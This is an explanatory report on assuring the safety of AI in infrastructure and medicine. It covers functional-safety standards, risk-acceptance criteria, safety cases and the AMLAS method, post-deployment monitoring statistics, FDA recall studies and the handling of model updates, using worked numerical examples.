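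The boundary between classes II and III depends on whether the extra methods are good enough, which experts have not settled. Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), a comment on the technical report, calls it an open question how to verify learned subsystems in safety-critical applications. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly finds a gap in showing that AI meets conventional good practice, and says that developers will need other kinds of safety argument.

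The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt these classes. The draft scope, given in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software directly and class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

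ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its first part, described in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. According to ISO/IEC, the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. Developers of class II systems could therefore have a new standard before they have all the documents needed to apply it.

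CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, try the system on test equipment first, and define when the plant must return to conventional automation or manual control. A human in the loop is a weak safeguard when a fault spreads in seconds, and manual control works only if staff still know how to do it. CISA and its partners acknowledge both problems, and recommend automatic safety thresholds and continued training in manual skills. New York regulators share the concern about manual skills. Utility Dive reports that their September 2026 audit of utilities warned of a "growing dependency" on AI.

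The three nuclear regulators say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. This is fair for a model that keeps changing, or for the very low failure rates that nuclear safety requires, but slightly overstated for a fixed model that engineers can test on a large sample of realistic demands, because the 3/n rule then gives a moderate upper limit on the failure probability. The regulators conclude that safety may have to come from the surrounding design, and that in some uses the consequences of failure may be too severe to justify AI.

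Regulators are still working out how to apply this. ONR (2026) discussed four examples from the British nuclear industry with more than 20 people from ten organisations. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise on real-time monitoring of nuclear plants. The American Public Power Association summarises a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) white paper on AI in real-time grid operations.

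| Document | Legal status |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary, unless a law, licence or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, not binding |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Voluntary |
| Paper by the three nuclear regulators | Neither requirements nor guidance |
| ONR's 2026 findings | Not a formal regulatory position |
| NERC white paper | Not binding |

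Operators' binding duties come from rules outside the voluntary documents. Nuclear operators must show their regulator that they adequately control the risks of their activities, whether or not they use AI. NERC's separate reliability standards are mandatory for the North American grid, and the EU AI Act can classify infrastructure uses of AI as high-risk. An operator who ignores the voluntary documents breaks no rule, but still needs another way to show that the plant is safe.

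### Replace the pipe or inspect it first

Most infrastructure decisions are slower than these, so there is often time to check a prediction before acting on it. Suppose a model flags a section of water main as dangerously corroded, and 20 percent of such flags are correct. Replacing the section costs $400,000. An inspection costs $30,000 and finds 90 percent of dangerous corrosion, with no false alarms. A dangerously corroded section has a 10 percent chance of bursting within the year, and a burst costs $10 million.

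| | Inspection and replacement | Expected cost of a burst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pipe alone | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Replace it at once | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Inspect, and replace if corroded | $102,000 | $20,000 | $122,000 |

Inspecting first is cheapest because it avoids all the needless replacements. The $20,000 is for corrosion that the inspection misses.

The best choice depends on *p*, the chance that the pipe is dangerously corroded. Leaving it alone costs $1,000,000 × *p*, and inspecting first costs $30,000 + $460,000 × *p*. The company should therefore inspect the pipe if *p* is between about 5.6 and 80 percent, leave it alone if *p* is lower, and replace it without inspecting it first if *p* is higher.

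These limits also depend on the network. The $10 million figure applies if a second main can supply the town. Without one, a burst might cost $100 million, and the range for inspection falls to between 0.35 and 27 percent. The company should then inspect some pipes that it could otherwise have left alone. It should also immediately replace some that it could otherwise have inspected, because an inspection can miss corrosion.

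Skipping an inspection because the model predicts that a pipe is sound is more dangerous than replacing a pipe needlessly. In its fictional case of AI that predicts generator failures, CISA names only premature replacement as a risk of a wrong prediction. In the pipe example here, a needless replacement wastes $400,000, but missing a dangerously corroded pipe has an expected cost of $1 million, or $10 million if there is no second main.

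To justify skipping inspections, the company has to know what share of the cleared pipes are dangerously corroded, which it can learn by inspecting a random sample. With a second main, the limit for that share is 5.6 percent. If inspections were perfect, 54 that found no dangerous pipe would be enough under the 3/n rule, at a cost of about $1.6 million. Without a second main, the limit is 0.35 percent, which would take about 860 inspections and cost $26 million. Since these inspections miss a tenth of dangerous corrosion, the company would need about 11 percent more of them in both cases.

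## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once tests have produced an estimate of the residual risk, someone has to decide whether it is tolerable. For a sepsis alert, the developer decides whether to sell it, a regulator may have to clear it, and the hospital decides whether to install it. The patients who bear the risk rarely have a say. In Britain, the duty to reduce a risk usually falls on whoever creates it. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, then decide whether that person or company has done enough to comply with the law, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains.

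### Three standards for one chlorine controller

Suppose a town of 50,000 people is considering a learned model to set the chlorine dose in its drinking water. Operators now set the dose by hand, and their mistakes cause an expected 0.2 deaths a year. Engineers estimate that the model would cause 0.1. An extra independent shut-off would cut this to 0.02 and cost £200,000 a year. Three common standards give different answers about the model without the shut-off:

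| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year | Passes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Add the shut-off unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | Unclear |
| No worse than present practice | At most 0.2 deaths a year | Passes |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) and applies to people outside the workforce who are exposed to a danger for the sake of society. For workers the limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE normally regards a risk above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and anything in between as tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The model's risk is 1 in 500,000 per resident, which is near the bottom of the middle range.

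The best reason for a fixed limit is that it protects each person. Without one, a large enough benefit to the town could justify any danger to a few residents. But this limit would allow five deaths a year from the town's water, and it gives a waterworks that meets it no reason to improve. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, even construction workers had an annual risk of death of only 1 in 21,438.

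A limit for each person also does not account for how many die at once. An expected 0.1 deaths a year could mean one accident every 500 years that kills 50 people. HSE proposes that an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The model's risk would be ten times that limit, and still twice the limit with the shut-off. But HSE based this figure on a cluster of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

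The second standard, ALARP, requires a company to keep adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, has the operator answer two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. The shut-off would prevent 0.08 expected deaths a year, worth £132,000, so it costs about 1.5 times its benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP might still require it because the standard is deliberately weighted towards safety.

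That bias, and the pressure to keep improving below any limit, are the main arguments for ALARP. Its weakness is that nobody has settled how large a disproportion counts as gross. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum factor of 10, which would oblige the town to spend up to £1.32 million a year on the shut-off. It says the factor should be lower for lower risks, but that the relationship is unclear. HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show, but engineers have had little time to establish any for learned controllers.

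Comparing the model with present practice is realistic, because if the town rejects the model, it keeps the operators, whose mistakes kill twice as many people. But if present practice is poor, a model can improve on it and still be poor. In the hospital records that Festor and colleagues used to test their sepsis treatment model, doctors gave little or no fluid and no blood-pressure drug in 53.7 percent of the cases where blood pressure was low. A model that did the same in half of those cases would count as an improvement. The 53.7 percent may also overstate the doctors' mistakes, because some may have had good reason to tolerate low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

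Standards can also slip if each new system is compared only with the one it replaced. The Swedish mammography trial was designed so that the AI would be acceptable if its results ruled out a 20 percent rise in interval cancers. If each new system were allowed a rate 20 percent higher than the last, the rate could double after four replacements, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. A hospital can prevent this by always comparing new systems with the original practice.

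All three results depend on the estimate of 0.1 deaths a year. If each fatal accident killed one person, the waterworks would need 30 years without a death to support that estimate with 95 percent confidence.

### Four strategies when the odds are unknown

Engineers often have to make a system safer without knowing how likely it is to fail. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe four strategies for this and apply them to machine learning. The measures for the sepsis alert are illustrations.

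| Strategy | Traditional example | Measure for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Leave doctors' antibiotic orders out of the model's inputs |
| Safety reserves | Build a structure to carry more than the expected load | Choose the model that does least badly under any plausible mix of patients |
| Safe failure | Fit an electrical fuse | Send patients with unfamiliar combinations of findings to a doctor, whatever their score |
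| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Let outside auditors examine the training data |

For inherently safe design, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read and inputs that cause the outcome. In a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, readable rules showed that the model relied on a pattern that would not last, because it came from contracts obliging staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed time. An explanation generated afterwards for an opaque model gives less assurance, because it is not the rule that the model uses. The safer model may score lower on ordinary accuracy tests.

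A safety reserve can be calculated. Let θ stand for an unknown condition, such as the mix of patients. R(h, θ) is the expected harm from model h under that condition, and R*(θ) is the lowest harm that any model could achieve if the developer knew θ. The developer chooses the model with the smallest value of

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ).

Suppose the lowest achievable harm is 10 units when few patients are elderly and 20 when many are. Model A causes 10 units of harm in the first setting and 40 in the second, while model B causes 13 and 26. At worst, A causes twice the lowest achievable harm and B causes 1.3 times as much, so the developer chooses B, although A is better when few patients are elderly. The reserve covers only the conditions that the developer thought to include.

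A model can fail safely by abstaining when its score is close to the decision threshold. An unfamiliar kind of patient may still get a confident score, so Varshney and Alemzadeh would have a person review every case with a rare combination of findings. There is time for this on a hospital ward, but a system that acts within milliseconds can only stop automatically.

Public audits are one procedural safeguard. Open code helps outsiders find hazards, but a learned model's behaviour also depends on its data, so auditors need the data as well as the code. Hospitals cannot simply publish patient records, but they could give an auditor confidential access.

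### A safety case for the sepsis alert

A developer who has taken such measures still has to explain why they are enough. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the main claim in a safety case for the sepsis alert might be that patients on the hospital's adult general wards come to no more harm with the alert than without it.

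In this argument, the alert can harm patients in two ways: staff may assume a patient is safe because it hasn't gone off, or a false alarm may lead to needless antibiotics. If that assumption delays nobody's treatment, and earlier treatment prevents more harm than the needless antibiotics cause, the main claim follows.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The alert detects sepsis on these wards | It flagged 180 of 300 septic patients in a silent trial | Future patients will resemble those in the trial |
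| Flagged patients get treatment sooner | The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.5 hours in a pilot | Staff will respond as quickly when nobody is watching |
| Silence does not delay treatment | Nurses carried out 98 percent of routine checks during the pilot | The checks still catch as much sepsis as before |
| Few false alarms lead to needless antibiotics | Doctors prescribed them after 6 of 400 false alarms | Reviewers can tell which prescriptions were needless |

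The last column lists what the hospital has to accept without proof. The first entry is the hardest to support, because the National Academies list as an open research question whether anyone can bound how much conditions in use will differ from those in testing.

Safety engineers call a doubt about any part of the case a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about a claim, about the evidence for it, and about the reasoning that connects them. If septic patients on one ward waited longer for antibiotics during the pilot, that would count against a claim. If the silent trial excluded patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, the evidence would be weaker than it looks. The reasoning also leaves out a third kind of harm, which is that nurses who answer alerts may neglect other patients.

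### York's method for learned components

The University of York developed a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements that someone can measure.
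3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify that the finished model meets its requirements.
6. Build it into the wider system and test it there.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and developers gather the evidence as they work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

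In the second stage, Hawkins and colleagues would set the required true-positive and false-positive rates for software that looks for cancer in X-rays according to how well human experts do and how closely a doctor checks each result. A model that meets the requirements in a clinic where a radiologist reads every image could therefore fall short in one where nobody does. The team also has to state which X-ray machines the software may be used with, since its performance may vary between them.

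Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to their sepsis treatment model. The original model learned from a reward for each patient who survived 90 days. They defined the four dangerous decisions, then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each one, a figure they found by trial and error. The estimated value fell from 99.5 points for the original model to 90 for the retrained one, but some drop was inevitable because the new scoring subtracts penalties. They call the approach necessary but not sufficient, and they did not intend the original model for use on patients.

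AMLAS covers only the model. It takes the acceptable level of risk as given and assumes the requirements passed down to the model are correct. A sepsis model could therefore meet its target of flagging 60 percent of cases and still warn the ward two hours too late. Hagiwara and colleagues add that arguments of this type do not fully address how doctors and AI work together. York has since placed AMLAS inside a wider framework, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents as a way to assess the whole system. According to the University of York, the framework also includes methods for ethics and for complex environments.

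### The charge of one-sided argument

A team that must argue that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias is one of the main objections to safety cases raised by Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

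Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, regard confirmation bias as a credible worry but reject the claim that teams only write safety cases at the end of development. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper about frontier AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) likewise argue that a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system is retired. They compare this to aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. A sepsis team that started its safety case early might notice in time that doctors' orders should not be among the model's inputs.

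Starting the safety case early does not remove its writers' interest in the result, so the case also needs a reviewer who gains nothing from approval. Such a reviewer would be more likely to ask about the patients whom nurses neglect while answering alerts. Some writers on frontier AI go further and want a separate "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a weak objection to using both, because the ministry's rejection of risk cases as a replacement does not settle whether they would help alongside safety cases.

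A reviewer can do little if the team has forgotten or hidden its own doubts. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 requirements for recording doubts. For the neglected patients, a card would record who raised the problem and when, which part of the system it concerns, why it matters, what the team did and what risk remains. The team also keeps the doubts it rejected, so that a later reviewer can check the reasons. The evidence that cards help is still limited to two case studies, with no user study. A team could also fill its cards with easily answered doubts, which is a good reason to let the outside reviewer add their own.

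Even a safety case that has been thoroughly challenged may not show how large the remaining risk is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes safety cases and quantitative risk models as complementary. The risk model traces the paths from hazard to harm and estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and the safety case uses these results as evidence for or against release. The paper is mainly about catastrophic misuse of advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, but this approach also suits a hospital. For example, the earlier estimate that a sepsis alert averts between 0.2 and 1.6 deaths per 10,000 encounters is a small risk model. A safety case that used this estimate would have to state that one of the estimate's inputs came from an older version of the software.

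Jackson and colleagues also warn that most such models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. The sepsis estimate multiplies the share of flagged patients whom staff would treat late by the benefit of treating them sooner. If staff mostly overlook mild cases, those patients gain less from earlier treatment than the average septic patient, and the estimate is too high.

### When one group bears more of the risk

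The average risk can be low even when some people face a higher one. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000, low enough for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to call it broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action because some landlords skipped safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

A sepsis alert can lower total harm and still raise it for one group. Suppose the software relies heavily on a fast pulse, which beta blockers suppress, and staff come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. In this invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 septic patients take beta blockers.

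| | Deaths without the alert | Deaths with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 other patients | 900 (10%) | 810 (9%) |
| 1,000 patients on beta blockers | 100 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 930 |

Someone who cares only about the total would install the alert, because 70 fewer people die. HSE objects that this reasoning sets no upper limit on the risk to any individual. Someone who thinks nobody should end up worse off would reject the alert because of the 20 extra deaths. That rule is hard to apply consistently, since almost any change in a hospital makes things worse for someone.

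A position between these gives extra weight to the 20 deaths because the alert would cause them, whereas the disease would have caused the 90 deaths that the alert prevents. The alert is then acceptable if each death it causes is given less than 4.5 times (90/20) the weight of each death it prevents. HSE's guidance for chemical sites instead required that no group or individual bear a relatively high risk that the operator could reasonably reduce.

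Here the hospital can reduce it by switching the alert off for patients on beta blockers and having nurses check them as before. Then 100 of these patients die and the total falls to 910, which is better by every one of these standards. The disagreement matters only when the hospital can't identify the group in advance or can't afford to treat it separately.

Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest adapting the four-fifths rule, a test for discrimination, so that a protected group's risk of harm is at most 5/4 of everyone else's. The alert fails this test, since 12/9 is about 1.33. But the test only compares the groups with each other, so the alert would pass with 112 deaths among the patients on beta blockers, 12 more than before the alert. The hospital could also pass by making the alert worse for the other patients. If 864 of them died instead of 810, the ratio would be exactly 5/4, with 54 more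 deaths and no benefit to anyone. A hospital that uses the ratio should therefore also check that no group's risk has risen.

A hospital may not be able to tell whether the alert raises deaths among septic patients on beta blockers. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 3,800 of these patients with the alert and another 3,800 without it to detect a rise in deaths from 10 to 12 percent. Few hospitals will ever have that many, so most will have to decide whether the risk is acceptable from what they know about how beta blockers affect the pulse and how the model uses pulse readings.

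## Monitoring, reporting and recall after release

A hospital that installs a sepsis alert has accepted it partly on assumptions, for instance that future patients will resemble those in the trial. The hospital needs monitoring to find out when an assumption stops being true. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

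### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | First sign of trouble | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hours to days | A new scanner, missing blood tests, different patients | A changed link between findings and disease |
| Outputs | Days to weeks | A sudden rise or fall in alerts | Alerts that go to the wrong patients at the usual rate |
| Overrides | Days to weeks | Staff who distrust the software or follow it blindly | Errors that staff accept |
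| Outcomes | Weeks to years | The errors themselves | Patients whom nobody follows up |

The quick signals can be measured without knowing the right answer. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested three of them on two chest X-ray products, using stored images from two British hospital groups. To monitor inputs, they looked for images unlike the rest, and most of those they found were of poor quality. To monitor outputs, they kept a running total for each finding, such as a collapsed lung, and raised an alarm when the evidence suggested that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. Outputs mostly stayed stable. The researchers could report both input and output results for only one hospital group, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and they collected the other group's data too late.

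For the third signal, readers accepted or rejected the software's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site and rose at the other, which Luis and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of growing overreliance. But the readers may have learned that the software was usually right. A hospital could distinguish between these explanations by occasionally testing its staff on old scans that the software is known to have misread. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the monitoring platform. The study tested whether the platform was feasible, not whether it prevented harm.

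Monitoring more signals also produces more false alarms. If a product reports ten findings and the hospital watches each for a rise and a fall, the hospital has 20 charts. If each chart has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

A model can get worse while its inputs look normal. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulation based on mental-health data, none of the 22 inputs showed a detectable shift although the model's predictive value was falling. A detector that compared predictions with outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately. The alarm lagged by several steps when outcomes were a week late, and never came when they were a month late. The missing alarm was largely due to the design, because a month was 18 steps and the simulation lasted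 only 20. A longer run might have produced an alarm, but only after the model had been failing for over a month.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose a radiology department's software has always made errors on 1 percent of scans, and specialists check 50 randomly chosen scans a week. How long would they need to notice that the error rate had risen to 2 percent? To detect a rise from *p* to *q*, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise, they need about

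n = [1.64 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

checked scans. This comes to about 800, or 16 weeks.

| Error rate before | Error rate after | Checked cases needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 800 | 16 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 31 years |

In every row, the specialists would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. With fewer errors, a doubled rate is too easy to confuse with bad luck, so the wait grows as errors become rarer. The wait is even longer for floods. If a system used to miss one in ten 10-year floods and now misses two in ten, it takes about 70 such floods to notice the change, or about 700 years at a single site.

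Meanwhile, the software stays in use. If the department handles 1,000 scans a week, the software makes 160 more errors over the 16 weeks than it would have at the old rate. If the right answer is known only after six months, the delay grows to 42 weeks and the extra errors to 420.

The wait is longer for small groups of patients. A group that makes up a tenth of all patients contributes five checked scans a week, so a doubling of its error rate takes three years to detect. Large failures show up much faster. If the error rate across all patients jumped from 1 to 10 percent, 30 checked scans would usually be enough to detect it, which would take less than a week.

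The specialists' checks have to include scans that the software called normal. Radiologists usually find errors by comparing their reports, but *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that there is no radiologist's report to compare when software issues the report alone. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software cleared.

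Labelling scans automatically takes less staff time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the software's results. Staff then inspect the disagreements. If 3 percent of these labels are wrong at random, detecting the same rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,800 cases instead of 800. A department that labelled 1,000 scans a week this way would still have enough cases in three weeks. But the errors may not be random. If the radiologist accepted the software's mistake, the report repeats it and the comparison shows no disagreement. Checking predictions against patient outcomes has a similar weakness, because doctors who act on a warning can prevent the event it predicted.

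A hospital should decide beforehand what it will do when monitoring reveals a possible problem. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends setting one threshold for investigating the software and another for suspending it. It also advises finding the cause before retraining the model. If a new scanner produces darker images, for example, correcting its settings may be safer than changing the model.

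### Recalls of AI devices

The list of recalls is the most visible record of failure across many hospitals. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues catalogued. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8 percent), a median of 458 days after authorisation. Both figures may be too low, because many of the devices were new and had had little time to be recalled.

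| Clinical study before authorisation | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference is weaker evidence for clinical studies than it looks, because it shrinks after adjustment for other features of the devices. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent of software-only devices. After adjustment, Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical device's chance of recall within a year is 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one. For devices with missing study information, the rate of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of a higher risk because their rule required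 only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above one. Their method also pulls uncertain effects towards zero, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clearer association between a lack of reported validation and recall. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled a total of 182 times. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), close to the ratio of 3.2 in the raw figures from Ren and colleagues. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether a device included hardware, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies drew on the same FDA list, so they are hardly independent.

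Lee and colleagues found that 43 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that took the same route to market. They suggest that the route overlooks early failures.

The studies seem to disagree about causes. Ren and colleagues found that problems of use, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected, were the most commonly reported kind for recalled devices (12 of the 43). *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to use error and 68 to software design. Another 37 were still under investigation.

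The difference lies mostly in who described the problem. Chen and colleagues used the causes that manufacturers gave for their recalls, while Ren and colleagues used incident reports and safety notices about the same devices, which may not describe the event that led to the recall. Both descriptions can be correct. If a nurse misreads a confusing screen, the hospital may report a use problem and the manufacturer may correct the software's design. The prominence of use problems is a good reason to monitor how staff use the model as well as the model itself, but it doesn't prove that these problems caused the recalls.

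### Why few recalls do not mean little harm

A recall is a company's correction or removal of a product that violates the laws the FDA enforces. According to Chen and colleagues, companies nearly always start recalls voluntarily, and the process is often slow to begin. The number of recalls therefore depends on how hard companies look for faults and how they label the remedy. A manufacturer could fix a fault that had hidden tumours with a routine update, and Lee and colleagues did not count updates that were not labelled as recalls. A recall may also concern a fault that injured no one, such as a faulty cable.

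Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Larger sales and better complaint handling could also explain this pattern, and a company that handles complaints well might have more recalls but fewer injured patients.

Incident reports are incomplete for a different reason. Someone has to realise that the software was at fault, and a cancer that software missed looks like any other late diagnosis. The FDA's database contains mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from doctors and nurses, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching incident report there and no matching safety notice in Europe.

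Counts of reports can rank hospitals in the wrong order. For example, a hospital that has 100 harmful errors and reports 2 percent of them would file two reports, while one that has 20 and reports 25 percent would file five. Some burdens on patients are never reported. MedTech Dive quotes Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, who told the FDA that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about changes in their care.

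Recalls and reports can show that a device has a particular fault, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many harmful errors went unreported or how many patients each device was used on.

### Updates within agreed limits

If monitoring shows that a model is getting worse, its manufacturer may want to update it. In the United States, a significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA. Crowell & Moring explain that a manufacturer can avoid this for changes it foresees by describing them in a predetermined change control plan in its first application. According to Covington, the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

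A plan for the sepsis alert might let the developer retrain the model every three months on recent patients, as long as it still flags at least 60 percent of septic patients in a new test. The plan would not cover adding a new input or extending the alert to children.

The test needs as much care as the list of changes. Suppose a model passes if it flags at least 60 percent of 500 septic patients. A retrained model that flags only 57 percent in the long run still has about a 9 percent chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests ten such versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 60 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require a margin above the pass mark. It should also include steps for restoring the previous version, because an update can pass its test and still fail on the wards.

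A plan also doesn't address a model that deteriorates while its software stays the same. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, but performance can drift without such a change. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that models which do not change on their own may need no monitoring. However, changes in patients and hospitals can still worsen these models' performance.

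### When the supplier changes the model

The urgency chatbot probably runs on a language model that someone else built. Its developer may rent the model from another company over the internet and add instructions, safety filters and a screen for patients. If the supplier updates the model, the chatbot's behaviour can change overnight even though its developer has changed nothing. Even an improved model can make the chatbot worse. The developer may have written its instructions to make a cautious model less alarming, and the same instructions could make a model that follows them more closely too reassuring.

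In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to a supplier's changes to a model, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Innolitics recommends negotiating the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. This is the most direct protection, although the supplier may eventually withdraw the old version. Innolitics has also proposed running the same tests every night, in case the supplier changes the model without notice.

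A nightly test would catch a broad change quickly, but could easily miss a rare and dangerous one. If an update causes dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 500 representative conversations has a 39 percent chance of containing an example. At one in 10,000, the chance is 5 percent. Repeating the same 500 conversations every night adds little if the failure occurs only with questions the test does not include.

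The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. Device developers could then refer to the file in their own applications with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could include known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. But suppliers have little incentive to disclose this, as the FDA concedes in its question about the files. Even with a file, the developer would still have to show that the finished chatbot is safe.

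### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring list three forms this monitoring could take: repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for a decline in performance.

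Innolitics argues strongly for exchanging study before release for monitoring afterwards. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the version that people actually use and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The FDA also doubts that generative devices can be fully tested beforehand, which supports this argument. Delay also harms people who now get no care, if the device would have helped them. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it builds testing systems for such devices, but that does not make its point about unforeseen failures wrong.

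The main objection to monitoring is that it finds faults only after they have reached patients. There are also practical doubts. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to take this approach. The agency may also need new legal powers to do so, though Lenz thinks it would not need them for the paper's ideas about testing before release.

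Manufacturers and hospitals also haven't agreed on who should monitor AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked how to do this monitoring, the manufacturers' group AdvaMed opposed new requirements, while the American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to be responsible and said that some hospitals lack the staff. If neither side takes on the duty, the FDA will have accepted less evidence before release without getting monitoring data in return.

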